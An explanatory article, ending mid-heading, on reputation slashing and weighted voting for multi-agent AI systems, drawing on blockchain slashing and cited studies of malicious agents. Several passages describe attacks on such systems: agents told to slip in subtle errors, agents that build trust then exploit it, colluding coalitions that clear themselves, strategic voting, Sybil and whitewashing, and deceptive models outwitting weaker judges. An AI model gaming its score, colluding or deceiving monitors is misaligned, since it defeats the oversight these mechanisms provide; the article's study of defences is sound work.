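# Reputation slashing as a sanction against malicious agents in multi-agent AI systems

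## What reputation slashing is and where it is used

Reputation slashing is a penalty in systems where many AI agents make decisions together. The agents vote on answers, rank one another's work or report one another's misconduct. The system computes a reputation score from each agent's past conduct, and this score usually sets the agent's voting weight. When the system judges that an agent has manipulated a vote or performed badly for a long time, it automatically cuts the agent's score, which reduces its influence on later decisions.

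An agent here is an AI system that acts under its own identifier. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can repair it, replace it or register it again. Reputation scores existed before such agents. Shopping sites like eBay and question-and-answer sites like Stack Exchange have long let users rate each other so that strangers can decide whom to trust.

### One round, from vote to penalty

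Suppose five agents have to choose between two candidate answers to a question. Each agent has a reputation score of 0.8, which the system uses as its voting weight. Four agents vote for the correct answer. The fifth votes for the other answer because its operator wants that answer to win. The correct answer wins by 3.2 to 0.8.

The system then judges whether each vote was sound, or was wrong or malicious. A crude design checks whether the vote agreed with the outcome, while a more careful one looks for a pattern over many rounds or tests agents on questions with known answers. Suppose the system rules against the fifth agent and cuts its score to 0.2. In the next round the five scores add up to 3.4, and the fifth agent's vote makes up about 6 percent of the total, down from 20 percent. The other four agents' votes rise to about 23.5 percent each, even though their scores haven't changed.

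Because an agent's voting power is its share of the total reputation, a system can also reduce it without lowering the agent's own score. In *Swarm Oracle* (2025), robots vote and then gain or lose reputation tokens. The system can penalise a robot that abstains by taking tokens from it or by issuing extra tokens to the robots that voted. The second method reduces the abstaining robot's influence without changing its balance.

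Once a designer has fixed the rules, most of this loop is arithmetic, but the verdict is a judgement and can be mistaken. Every design must tolerate some false positives, which are honest agents that the system penalises.

### Where the word comes from

The term "slashing" comes from cryptocurrency. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, the participants who approve new blocks of transactions have influence in proportion to the money they own or deposit. Early versions had a flaw that developers called "nothing at stake". When the chain split into two competing histories, a participant could sign both without losing anything, so they had a reason to back an attacker's version too in case it won.

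In *Slasher*, a post on the Ethereum blockchain's blog, Buterin (2014) proposed penalizing participants who sign rival blocks at the same height. Anyone who found two such signatures by the same participant could publish them as evidence. The protocol would then give 33 percent of the cheat's signing reward to the person who published the evidence and destroy the rest. Buterin chose the name to express the algorithm's "harshly punitive nature".

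That first version took only the reward. Three years later, *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) put at risk the entire deposit of a validator, a participant who has deposited coins to vote on blocks. It limited the penalty to two offences: casting two different votes for the same height in the chain, and casting one vote within the span of another. The validator's own signed votes prove either offence, so nobody has to judge whether a vote was good.

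Ethereum's current rules are more lenient toward a lone offender. According to the network's documentation, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, the protocol immediately burns a small part of the deposit and removes the validator over 36 days. Halfway through, it applies a further penalty that grows with the amount of stake slashed around the same time, up to the whole deposit, because an isolated violation poses little threat while many at once may be an attack. Experience so far supports the view that isolated violations pose little threat. According to eth2book.info's *Slashing*, all but one of Ethereum's slashings so far appear to have come from operators who ran the same validator keys on two machines, perhaps to stay online more reliably. Even conclusive proof of a violation therefore doesn't show that the operator acted maliciously.

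*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) extends the term "slashing" to AI. In its network, models rank one another's answers, and an agent's "stake" is the computing work it did for qualifying tests plus the reputation it has earned since.

### What changes when the forfeit is a score

Unlike a financial stake, a reputation score does not require an agent to put up capital. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) point out in *Tempting the Agent*, an economic model of agent markets, that a larger stake may discourage cheating but can also make honest operation more expensive. Scores avoid that expense and let in agents whose operators have little money, though an agent must first do useful work or pass tests to earn one.

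Slashed reputation also cannot compensate anyone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that agents post a bond before taking on high-consequence tasks, and that a forfeited bond go to an insurance pool or to the party the agent harmed. When a system slashes a score, the points disappear. This leaves no money to compensate someone who acted on the result of a rigged vote or, unlike in Buterin's scheme, to pay whoever spotted the manipulation.

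The number of reputation points an agent loses is a poor measure of how much the penalty harms it. A coin has a market price, so losing one costs every holder roughly the same. Reputation in Larin and colleagues' network has no market price because it is tied to a single identity and cannot be sold. Its value comes from the influence and work it brings. Gatta and colleagues write this value as a function v(F, M), where F is how good the agent's record is, M is how much evidence supports that record, and v is the amount of business that others entrust to the agent as a result. An agent whose operator plans to shut it down next week has almost nothing to lose, even if it has the same score as an agent with years of work ahead of it.

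The last change is weaker evidence. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) distinguishes algorithmic slashing, in which a protocol penalizes based on objectively verifiable evidence with no human involved, from social slashing, which relies on an outside authority such as a court or a governance vote. Reputation slashing is automated like algorithmic slashing but usually lacks its proof. If one participant signs two rival blocks, the signatures themselves prove the violation. But a vote for a bad answer may be an attack, a bug or an honest error, and its signature doesn't show which.

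### Penalties and adjustments that resemble it

Reputation scores fall for many reasons, and an agent can be disadvantaged without any change to its score. Four mechanisms in particular are often confused with slashing.

Many systems let old reputation decay so that early participants cannot rely on it forever. In Larin and colleagues' network, an inactive agent loses a fixed fraction of its score each round. In *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, an inactive agent keeps its average score, but the system treats that average as based on less evidence. Both forms of decay apply without any finding of wrongdoing and stop when the agent becomes active again.

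**Ordinary updates.** A reputation score is partly a measurement, so bad work should lower it. *TRUST* (2026), a framework for decentralised AI services with human auditors, uses a typical rule. After each vote, the auditor's new score is nine tenths of the old one, plus one tenth if the vote agreed with the consensus. An auditor at 0.9 who gets one vote wrong drops to 0.81, and a correct vote next time brings the score back to about 0.83. The drop is a revised estimate of the auditor's accuracy, not a punishment. A slash is a further, deliberate cut, larger than the new evidence about accuracy would justify by itself. The boundary is blurry in practice, because a rule that subtracts several times as many points for an error as it adds for a success is an update with a penalty built in.

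**Loss of a financial stake.** Reputation slashing is easily confused with financial slashing. In *TRUST*, an auditor who votes against the consensus may lose money, which the framework calls slashing. The auditor forfeits money rather than reputation, but reputation affects the probability of the loss, which falls linearly from a maximum at a score of zero to a minimum at a perfect score. A system can also take both a deposit and reputation from the same agent for the same offence.

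Ethereum removes the validators it slashes, which may be why people confuse slashing with expulsion. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated the two separately, using agents that report each other for breaking rules. In one design, the system removes any agent whose report a checker rejects. In another, a false report only makes the agent's later reports count for less. Removal punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of false accusations, while a reputation cut leaves the agent a chance to recover.

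A large enough cut in reputation comes close to expulsion. Larin and colleagues reset an agent's score to zero once it falls below a set level, the slashing threshold, and the agent must then pass its qualifying tests again. Johnson also describes quarantine, which is neither slashing nor expulsion. It reduces the voting weight of an agent that seems to be malfunctioning, much as a slash would, but treats the problem as a fault to repair rather than as misconduct. If the agent is repaired in time, the episode does not count toward heavier sanctions.

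### Where systems use it

Networks of models that rank one another's answers, such as Fortytwo, weight each model's rankings by its reputation and cut the scores of models that consistently rank badly. In shared knowledge bases like Johnson's, agents vote on which contributions to accept, and a sanction lowers the score that determines how much the offender's vote counts. Peer-reporting systems use the accuser's score to decide how seriously to take an accusation, so they penalize agents that make false ones. On agent marketplaces, the score helps determine which agents get hired, and customers may look it up in public registries such as those examined in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026).

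The term "slashing" is not used consistently. Larin and colleagues apply it to the reputation score itself. Johnson uses "graduated sanctions" for mechanisms with much the same function, and Ye and Steinhardt use "reputation penalties". Elsewhere, "slashing" still mostly means the loss of money, so a search for the word finds more about deposits than about votes.

### Deterrence and containment

Cutting an agent's reputation can serve two purposes, deterrence and containment, and a system may achieve one but not the other. Deterrence prevents misconduct because the agent or its operator expects to lose by it. Containment reduces the agent's influence to limit the harm it can do, whether or not it responds to incentives.

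Johnson draws this line because many AI agents keep no memory from one interaction to the next, and such an agent cannot learn from a penalty it doesn't remember. Its operator may be more attentive, so Johnson's protocol lets agents and operators look up an agent's standing and notifies the operator when sanctions become serious. If the operator ignores the notice, the agent's reduced weight still limits the damage. However, Johnson's simulation of the protocol never exercised the graduated sanctions, so no results yet support this argument about design.

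*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes a system that assigns tasks to language-model agents partly on the basis of reputation, and gives misbehaving agents fewer tasks or isolates them altogether. In tests that included constantly and intermittently misbehaving agents, the system reached an output containment rate of 99.3 percent, and its task success recovered to 99.8 percent. These figures measure how well the system kept bad work out, not whether fear of losing reputation made any agent behave better.

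Attacks are hard to deter, even when real money is at risk. The usual argument for slashing on blockchains is that a validator must incriminate itself before it can recruit accomplices. In Chung and Liu-Zhang's model, validators avoid this by first registering their willingness to attack, which is not an offence. If too few register, there is no attack and nobody loses anything. If enough do, they attack together and use their control of the chain to keep the evidence against them out of it. Joining is an equilibrium for any positive gain, however small relative to the deposits. The model is idealised, requires a very large coalition and ignores the possible fall in the coin's value after an attack. But the accused can also control enforcement in any reputation system where the agents' own votes decide the verdicts, because a coalition with most of the voting weight can clear itself.

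Smaller attackers can evade slashing in other ways, which threaten both of its purposes. In a Sybil attack, one operator runs many identities to gain influence, so slashing any one of them removes only a fraction of the operator's votes. In whitewashing, an attacker abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. How well either works depends largely on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity and how much weight the system gives a newcomer's vote.

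## How a reputation score becomes voting power

One formula turns an agent's record into a score, and a second turns that score into a voting weight. Many designs skip the second formula and use the score as the weight. This is simpler, but it gives mediocre agents more influence than their accuracy justifies and very accurate agents less.

### Two common scores

The Beta score is the share of an agent's past outcomes that were good, adjusted so that a short record cannot produce an extreme value. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed it for electronic commerce in *The Beta Reputation System*. For an agent with g good outcomes and b bad ones,

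score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 are the prior. They have the same effect as starting every agent with one good and one bad outcome, so a newcomer scores 0.5. The formula gives the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of reliability is given the agent's record.

The exponential moving average keeps no count of outcomes. After each vote the system computes

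new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for a good vote and 0 for a bad one, and λ sets how fast the score moves. The rule that *TRUST* applies to its auditors is a moving average with λ = 0.1.

A single bad vote affects the two scores very differently, depending on when it comes. In the table, both scores start at 0.5, λ is 0.1, and every vote before the bad one is good.

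| Good votes before the bad one | Beta score | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.83 → 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.99 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 → 0.998 | 1.00 → 0.90 |

A bad vote lowers the Beta score by the current score divided by g + b + 3, so the drop shrinks as the record grows. This is sound if the agent's reliability never changes, since one more vote adds little evidence to a record of a thousand, but it is dangerous if a trusted agent turns malicious. After 100 good votes, an agent must cast 101 bad ones before its Beta score falls below 0.5, whereas its moving average falls below 0.5 after seven. However, under the moving average, an honest agent with a thousand good votes loses a tenth of its score for one mistake.

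Designers can compromise by multiplying older feedback in the Beta score by a discount factor. Jøsang and Ismail's original version already did this, as Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*. With a factor of 0.9 per vote, even a perfect record never counts for more than ten outcomes. One bad vote then lowers an established agent's score from 0.92 to 0.83, almost as large a drop as with the moving average. Sporas, an older reputation system described in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), instead makes smaller updates to the scores of users with high reputations.

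Chard and colleagues built Cairn, a platform where agents rate tools, data sources and one another. Evidence loses half its weight every three days, and Cairn pulls scores with little evidence behind them towards 0.5. If a newcomer's only rating is the worst possible one, its Beta mean falls to 1/3 but the score that Cairn reports falls only to 0.458, so one hostile rater can't do much damage. Penalties also weaken as the evidence behind them ages. In the platform's simulations, agents that turned bad lost most of their traffic, but their scores drifted back towards 0.5 while nobody was rating them, and they returned to use and had to be detected again.

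### From score to weight

The classical result on how to weight votes is from 1982. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013) set out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Nitzan and Paroush considered voters who choose between two equally likely answers. Each voter is right with a known probability p, independently of the others. The rule that errs least often is a weighted majority with

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)).

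This weight is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. Before anyone votes, the odds between the two answers are even. A vote from an agent that is right 80 percent of the time multiplies the odds that its answer is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a vote from an agent that is right 60 percent of the time multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

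| Accuracy p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 |

The agent at 0.8 should therefore get about 3.4 times the weight of the agent at 0.6, whereas using accuracy itself as the weight would give a ratio of only 1.33. Suppose one agent at 0.8 votes for A and three agents at 0.6 vote for B. The odds favour A by 4 to 3.375, so A wins with logarithmic weights. With accuracies as weights, B would win by 1.8 to 0.8.

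Berend and Kontorovich also showed that the probability of a wrong group decision shrinks roughly exponentially as the sum of (p − ½) × ln(p/(1 − p)) across all agents grows. An agent with p = 0.8 adds 0.416 to this sum and an agent with p = 0.6 adds 0.041, so a system that wrongly silences one agent at 0.8 may need about ten at 0.6 to make up for it.

In practice, the system has to estimate p from the agent's record. An agent that was right in all three of its votes would have an estimated accuracy of 100 percent and therefore infinite weight, but the Beta prior prevents this by scoring the agent at 0.8. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the cautious weight p − ½, which stays finite but can't take full advantage of a single outstanding voter. Even after 100 judged votes with 80 right, the plausible range for the agent's logarithmic weight runs from about 0.9 to 2.0.

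The formula gives a negative weight to an agent that is wrong more often than right, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer. This works for a faulty agent but is risky with a malicious one, which can push the group towards the wrong answer by voting for the correct one if it knows its weight is negative. If its weight is zero instead, its vote has no effect.

Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption. AI agents often violate it, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

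### How much a cut achieves

Suppose eleven agents vote on a question with two possible answers. Seven are honest, and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Four are malicious and always vote for the wrong answer. If all the weights are equal, the correct answer needs six votes, so at least six of the seven honest agents must be right. The group therefore chooses the wrong answer about 42 percent of the time.

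| Weight of each malicious agent | Honest agents that must be right | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 7 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 of 7 | 15% |
| 0 | 4 of 7 | 3% |

The error falls in steps, to 15 percent once the malicious agents' weight is below 0.75 and to 3 percent once it is below 0.25. In this group, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.8 therefore doesn't reduce the error, and cutting it to 0.2 reduces the error as much as a cut to zero would.

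Cutting an honest agent's voting power by mistake also raises the error. Silencing one honest agent along with the four malicious ones raises it from 3 to about 6 percent, assuming that a coin toss breaks ties. Silencing only the honest agent raises it from 42 to 54 percent.

An agent that is always wrong hardly needs slashing, as long as the system learns the true answers. Five bad votes lower its Beta score from 0.5 to 0.14, while an honest agent with four good votes out of five has a score of 0.71. Ordinary updating therefore leaves the attacker with less than a quarter of the honest agent's weight. Slashing matters more against an agent that votes honestly most of the time and manipulates only the few votes its operator wants to win, because its average score stays high.

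### The weighted majority algorithm

A system can also learn the weights as it goes, without estimating each agent's accuracy. Littlestone and Warmuth described the standard method in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. Every agent starts with a weight of 1, and the group follows the weighted majority. Once the true answer is known, the system multiplies each wrong agent's weight by 1 − ε, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

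Reducing an agent's voting weight after each mistake can defeat even a large malicious majority. Suppose one agent is always right, ten are always wrong, all start with a weight of 1, and each mistake halves an agent's weight. The malicious agents' combined weight starts at 10 and falls to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625. The group decides wrongly in the first four votes, and from the fifth vote on the good agent outweighs the other ten.

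The general guarantee compares the group with its best member. If there are N agents and the best of them makes m mistakes, then for ε below one half the number of mistakes M that the group makes satisfies

M ≤ 2(1 + ε)m + 2 ln(N)/ε.

The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves this by tracking the total weight, which starts at N. Whenever the group errs, agents holding at least half of the total weight voted for the wrong answer, so cutting their weights leaves at most 1 − ε/2 of the total. After M group mistakes, the total is at most N(1 − ε/2)^M. The best agent's weight is (1 − ε)^m, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the bound.

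The number of malicious agents affects the bound on mistakes only through ln(N), so multiplying the population by ten adds at most 4.6/ε mistakes. But the argument depends on two conditions, and a malicious majority wins if either fails.

**The true answers must become known.** If the system treats the winning answer as the true one, the ten malicious agents win the first vote and the honest agent's weight is halved. After four votes, the honest agent has a sixteenth of its original weight, while the others have lost nothing.

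**At least one agent must be good.** The bound is roughly twice the best agent's mistakes, so it is weak unless that agent is very accurate. If the best of eleven agents is wrong in 200 votes out of 1,000, even the ideal ε guarantees only that the group makes at most about 488 mistakes, close to the 500 expected from tossing a coin. No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than twice the best agent's mistakes, because an adversary that can predict the group's choice can make that choice wrong. Picking one agent at random, with probability proportional to its weight, removes the factor of two and lowers the guarantee to about 244 expected mistakes.

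Harsher cuts work faster when some agent is perfect. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) considers a rule that permanently ignores an agent after its first mistake. If one of eleven agents is perfect, the group errs at most three times, because every group mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining voters. But the rule fails once every agent has erred, because no voters remain. If honest agents are right 80 percent of the time, the chance that any of the seven in the earlier example still has a vote after 20 rounds is about 8 percent.

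The gentler algorithm has a related weakness over long periods. If each mistake cuts an agent's weight by 10 percent, an agent with 20 fewer mistakes than another has about eight times its weight. Two equally accurate agents can drift that far apart by luck within about a thousand votes. Voting power then concentrates in a few agents, and the group loses the benefit of pooling its votes. When seven agents have equal weights and are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is wrong in 3 percent of votes, compared with 20 percent for any one agent alone.

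### Caps and floors

A cap on each agent's voting weight limits the concentration of voting power and the damage a trusted agent can do if it becomes malicious. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with ten agents that solve a geometry problem. Seven honest agents find the right centre of a circle, but three malicious agents with high reputations outvote them. To do so, the malicious agents need an average weight more than 7/3 of the honest agents' average.

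The choice of formula affects how easily attackers can outvote honest agents. Suppose three attackers have earned scores of 0.99 and seven honest agents have scores of 0.8. If the scores are used directly as weights, the attackers lose by 2.97 to 5.6. With logarithmic weights, they win by 13.8 to 9.7. The logarithmic formula is best when voters are honest, but it gives the most power to an agent that has earned trust in order to abuse it. Using plain scores crudely limits that power.

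Zhang and colleagues limit the combined influence of all agents that run on the same underlying model, and they judge each current answer as well as the agent's history. They tested the method on mathematics, coding and emotion-labelling tasks, with three malicious agents out of ten and seven kinds of attack. Among the seven existing methods in the comparison, plain majority voting was best on three of four measures without attacks, while a Beta score was best on three of the four under attack. Past reputation by itself therefore helped mostly under attack. In mathematics, the new design scored 66.75 percent without attacks and 61.95 percent with them, against 59.25 and 54.37 percent for the best existing method. Its results on the other tasks were mixed.

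A floor guarantees every agent a little influence. In the eleven-agent example, four attackers do no harm if the floor is below a quarter of the honest weight, but an operator with hundreds of identities collects the floor hundreds of times. The main argument for keeping low-scoring agents involved is that the system continues to gather evidence about them. Chard and colleagues simulated three ways of choosing which agent to call on and compared how well each detected liars, using the F1 score, which is 1 when detection is perfect. Random choice scored 1.00 and choice in proportion to reputation scored 0.94. A strict filter that excluded agents with low reputations scored 0.07, because agents that were never called on generated no evidence. A voting system can avoid this problem without a floor if it keeps recording and judging votes that carry no weight.

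### Credibility scores in teams with a malicious majority

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) tested learned weights on language models in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*. In the main experiments, teams of five agents answered a series of questions. Two agents were faithful, and the researchers instructed the other three to slip subtle errors into their answers without revealing themselves. The agents exchanged messages and could revise their answers. A coordinator model, which the researchers assumed was trustworthy, then combined the answers using each agent's credibility score.

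A separate judge model, GPT-4o mini, supplied the feedback. It gave the team's final answer a reward r between −1 and 1, and divided responsibility for that answer among the agents as contribution scores that add up to 1. The system then updated each agent's credibility:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + 0.1 × contribution × r).

Contribution measures how much an agent influenced the result, and the reward shows whether that influence helped. A persuasive attacker therefore has a high contribution score and loses credibility quickly when the team is wrong. This resembles the weighted majority algorithm, except that the size of the penalty depends on how much the agent contributed to the bad result, and good results raise credibility.

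When agents answer without talking to each other, Ebrahimi and colleagues compute contributions as Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's reward. The system calculates how much the reward changes when it adds an agent's answer to those of each possible subset of the other agents, then averages these changes. This gets harder as teams grow, because the number of subsets doubles with each extra agent. Conversation makes it harder still, because removing an agent could change what the others say, so in teams that talk, the judge reads the message log and assigns the contributions.

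An agent that takes all the blame loses at most 10 percent of its credibility per question, and one with an average share of the blame loses 2 percent. In one published example, the team got a question wrong and the judge gave two agents contributions of 0.4 each. Their credibility fell from 0.403 to 0.395 and from 0.456 to 0.447, while the credibility of two agents with no contribution rose slightly. From these figures, the system also appears to rescale the scores to keep their total constant, so that some agents gain credibility when others lose it.

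The table shows accuracy in teams with randomly chosen communication links. The comparison is the same coordinator without the credibility scores.

| Model behind the agents | Grade-school maths, without → with scores | Multiple-choice maths and statistics, without → with scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 39.5% → 47.5% | 20.5% → 35.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 6% → 12% | 12% → 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 65% → 75.5% | 17.5% → 43% |

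Across all tasks and team structures, most gains from credibility scores were between 5 and 26 percentage points. The largest was 51 points, for Llama on open-ended research questions, but in one setting the scores lowered Mistral's performance by 7 points. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy stayed near 31 percent with anywhere from one to four malicious agents out of five. When the agents did not communicate, the gains in fully correct answers were smaller, from 2 to 6 points.

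Simple majority voting did better than credibility scoring on grade-school maths, even though most of the team was malicious. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this partly to errors by the judge, which had trouble measuring each agent's contribution in long chains of reasoning. Also, unlike the always-wrong agents in the eleven-agent example, the attackers sometimes adopted the right answer when faithful agents persuaded them.

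The judge was the weak point. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o mini with the small Llama model, the accuracy of the Qwen team on grade-school maths fell by 54 percent. On coding problems, even GPT-4o mini often rewarded programs that did not work, which corrupted the scores. A better judge would help, but the researchers acknowledge that having a strong judge do the task itself might be more effective. The test shows that weights can overcome a malicious majority when there is a fairly reliable outside verdict. It used small models and scripted attackers, so it is weaker evidence about capable agents that hide their intentions.

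### The Deliberative Curation simulation

Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases has no outside judge of this kind. Its voting weight blends two measures:

weight = γ × Beta score + (1 − γ) × global trust,

where γ sets the balance between them. Global trust comes from EigenTrust, a method designed for file-sharing networks in which an endorsement counts for more if it comes from an agent that others trust. The calculation starts from a few agents that an administrator vouches for and passes trust along the links between agents until the values settle. The protocol keeps the final weight between a floor and a cap, and newcomers vote at the floor.

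Reviewers vote +1, 0 or −1 on each contribution, and the protocol multiplies each vote by the reviewer's weight and adds the results. In the simulation, a total of at least 0.6 meant acceptance and a total of −0.3 or lower meant rejection, with a minimum of three reviewers. In the full protocol, an arbiter decides the cases in between. Slashing several reviewers makes any decision harder to reach because the thresholds are fixed and don't shrink with the reviewers' combined weight. For example, three reviewers with weights of 0.15 could not accept a contribution even if they all voted for it, because their total would be only 0.45.

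Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven types in a moderate scenario and a stress scenario.

| Type | Moderate | Stress | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 25% | Votes according to true quality |
| Lazy | 15% | 10% | Approves everything |
| Malicious | 10% | 20% | Manipulates votes strategically |
| Broken | 10% | 10% | Fails intermittently |
| Strategic | 10% | 15% | Games the system within its rules |
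| Sycophant | 10% | 10% | Copies the voter with the highest reputation |
| Adaptive | 5% | 10% | Builds trust, then exploits it |

Each run lasted 500 rounds and produced 1,000 contributions, half of them good. Five reviewers assessed each contribution. Johnson ran every configuration 30 times. The main measure was precision, the share of accepted contributions that were good.

| Configuration | Moderate | Stress |
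|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Simple majority vote | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| Protocol without reputation weighting | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Protocol without concealed voting | 0.744 | 0.721 |
| One agent with a high reputation decides | 0.690 | 0.621 |
| Everything accepted | 0.509 | 0.430 |

Reputation weighting added 3.2 percentage points of precision in the moderate scenario and 6.9 under stress. Under stress, the protocol also accepted 97 percent of the good contributions, compared with 90 percent for majority voting, so the gain did not come from rejecting more. The protocol's formal sanctions never triggered, so the gain came entirely from ordinary score updates and does not measure what a deliberate slash would add.

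Concealed voting, which hides each vote until voting closes, mattered more: it improved results by 8.2 points in the moderate scenario and 8.6 under stress. If votes are visible, the sycophants copy the most reputable voter, whose opinion then counts several times over. Weighted voting makes this worse, because a high reputation both increases that voter's weight and leads others to copy it. The size of the effect depends on Johnson's assumptions, though, because a fixed share of the simulated agents were programmed to copy.

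Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings of 1,670 notes from Community Notes, a programme in which users of X rate explanatory notes on posts. On notes with 5 to 15 ratings, the protocol agreed with the platform's final decision in 99.5 percent of cases, compared with 98.0 percent for majority voting. On notes with more than 200 ratings, it agreed in 95.0 percent of cases, compared with 98.2 percent for majority voting. Concealing ratings made no difference in this test because the human raters already could not easily see one another's ratings. The results suggest that weighting votes helps when they are few and noisy, but can do harm when there are many independent votes.

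### When the vote supplies its own verdicts

Agents in Johnson's simulation gained reputation for voting with the weighted majority, whether or not that majority was right. The simulation also flipped 15 percent of these agreement signals at random to imitate real uncertainty. Johnson argues that honest agents' scores will rise above those of malicious agents, provided that honest agents hold most of the voting weight. But reputation weighting is supposed to produce that honest majority. Johnson admits that "this argument is circular" and offers it only as a claim about stability. The system reinforces an honest weighted majority that already exists, but it may never reach one from a bad start, for example if a malicious minority has enough initial reputation to prevent it.

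In the eleven-agent example, seven agents are honest and four are malicious. Suppose each agent's vote is weighted by its score, which is the share of recent votes in which it agreed with the winner. This score can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. At first, the honest agents agree with the winner 67 percent of the time and the malicious agents 42 percent. Using these scores as weights reduces wrong decisions from 42 to 15 percent. The next scores are 79 percent for the honest agents and 15 percent for the malicious ones, and wrong decisions fall to 3 percent.

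If a malicious agent replaces one honest agent, honest agents still outnumber malicious ones six to five, but the correct answer wins only if all six are right, which happens in 26 percent of votes. Each honest agent then agrees with the winning answer 46 percent of the time, and each malicious agent 74 percent. Once these scores become voting weights, the five attackers outweigh the six honest agents and win every vote, even when all six are right. An honest majority can still lose if the attackers vote as a bloc and the honest agents make independent mistakes.

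Johnson's stress scenario worked even though only 25 percent of the agents were honest, probably because the others did not vote as a bloc. For example, a lazy agent that approves everything votes correctly on every good contribution. Chard and colleagues found a similarly sharp limit when they simulated agents that gave every peer the lowest possible rating. While these slanderers were a minority, the system wrongly flagged almost no honest agents. As their number approached that of the honest raters, the system flagged nearly all the honest agents.

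## How the system decides that an agent has misbehaved

A reputation system cannot observe an agent's intentions, so it compares the agent's vote with a reference and counts a mismatch against the agent. The easiest reference to obtain is the result of the vote, but using it can penalize agents that voted correctly when the result is wrong.

### Five sources of a verdict

| Source | Compared with the vote | Cost | Typical error |
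|---|---|---|---|
| Final vote | The winning answer | Almost nothing | Penalises correct agents when the majority is wrong |
| Test questions | An answer the system already has | Writing and renewing tests | Misses agents that cheat only on real questions |
| Later outcomes | What actually happened | Waiting | Leaves many votes unjudged and confuses bad luck with bad judgement |
| Checking model | Another model's answer | Extra model calls | Shares the agents' mistakes, and stronger agents can fool it |
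| Human ruling | A person's opinion | Wages and delay | Varies between people |

Systems often judge an agent by whether it agreed with the final vote, because the result lets them judge every voter immediately. Larin and colleagues measure how often an agent's comparisons between answers match the final ranking. Johnson records a bad outcome for an agent whenever it votes against the final decision.

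Test questions avoid this dependence on other voters. Larin and colleagues generate tests from templates, changing the numbers and wording or merging several problems into one, so that operators can't rely on stored answers. But a question can serve as a test only if someone has already solved it. Tests also reveal incompetence better than disloyalty, because an agent that manipulates only the votes its operator cares about can pass every test.

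A system can check forecasts, and other judgements that events eventually settle, against what later happens. But a single outcome is weak evidence, because an agent that gave an event an 80 percent chance may have judged well even if the event didn't happen.

A checking model can judge almost any kind of behaviour, but it tends to favour agents whose answers match its own. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected their correct answers to questions it got wrong. Deception makes judging even less reliable. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) found that judge models did worse than random guessing against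 deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

Human rulings aren't necessarily safer. The 2025 version of *TRUST* sends each step of a model's reasoning to a program, a language model or a person, depending on the step's difficulty. Its worked example uses assumed, not measured, error rates of zero for programs, 5 percent for language models and 30 percent for people. The human rate is highest partly because people get the hardest steps. With these rates and the example's penalty settings, an honest human auditor would lose money on 6 to 15 percent of votes, depending on reputation, but still profit on average.

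### Why agreement rewards guessing the winner

Larin and colleagues claim that their network gives agents "no incentive for strategic voting or manipulation". An agent's reputation depends on its agreement with the final consensus, which comes from everyone's evaluations, so the researchers expect agents to do best by ranking accurately.

The argument works only while an agent expects the others to be right. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure that answer A is better than answer B, but from experience with similar questions it expects B to win with a probability of 70 percent. A vote for A then has a 30 percent chance of matching the result. If the agent's score is 0.8 and the system uses a moving average with λ = 0.1, its expected new score is 0.75 after voting for A and 0.79 after voting for B. An agent that wants a high score should therefore vote for the answer it expects to win, however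 sure it is that the other answer is better.

Honest voting can still be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs the same. If the others vote honestly and are usually right, an agent's own judgement is a good guide to how they will vote. But if every agent always voted for the longer answer, that would be an equilibrium too, since any agent that voted differently would lose reputation.

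Larin and colleagues partly protect against this by also comparing rankings with known answers that they hold back. But the usual standard is still the consensus, which can be wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, their network chose the right answer 85.9 percent of the time. On the remaining questions, an agent that ranked a correct answer above the winner would have lost ranking accuracy for it.

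### Bribes and a disputed vote

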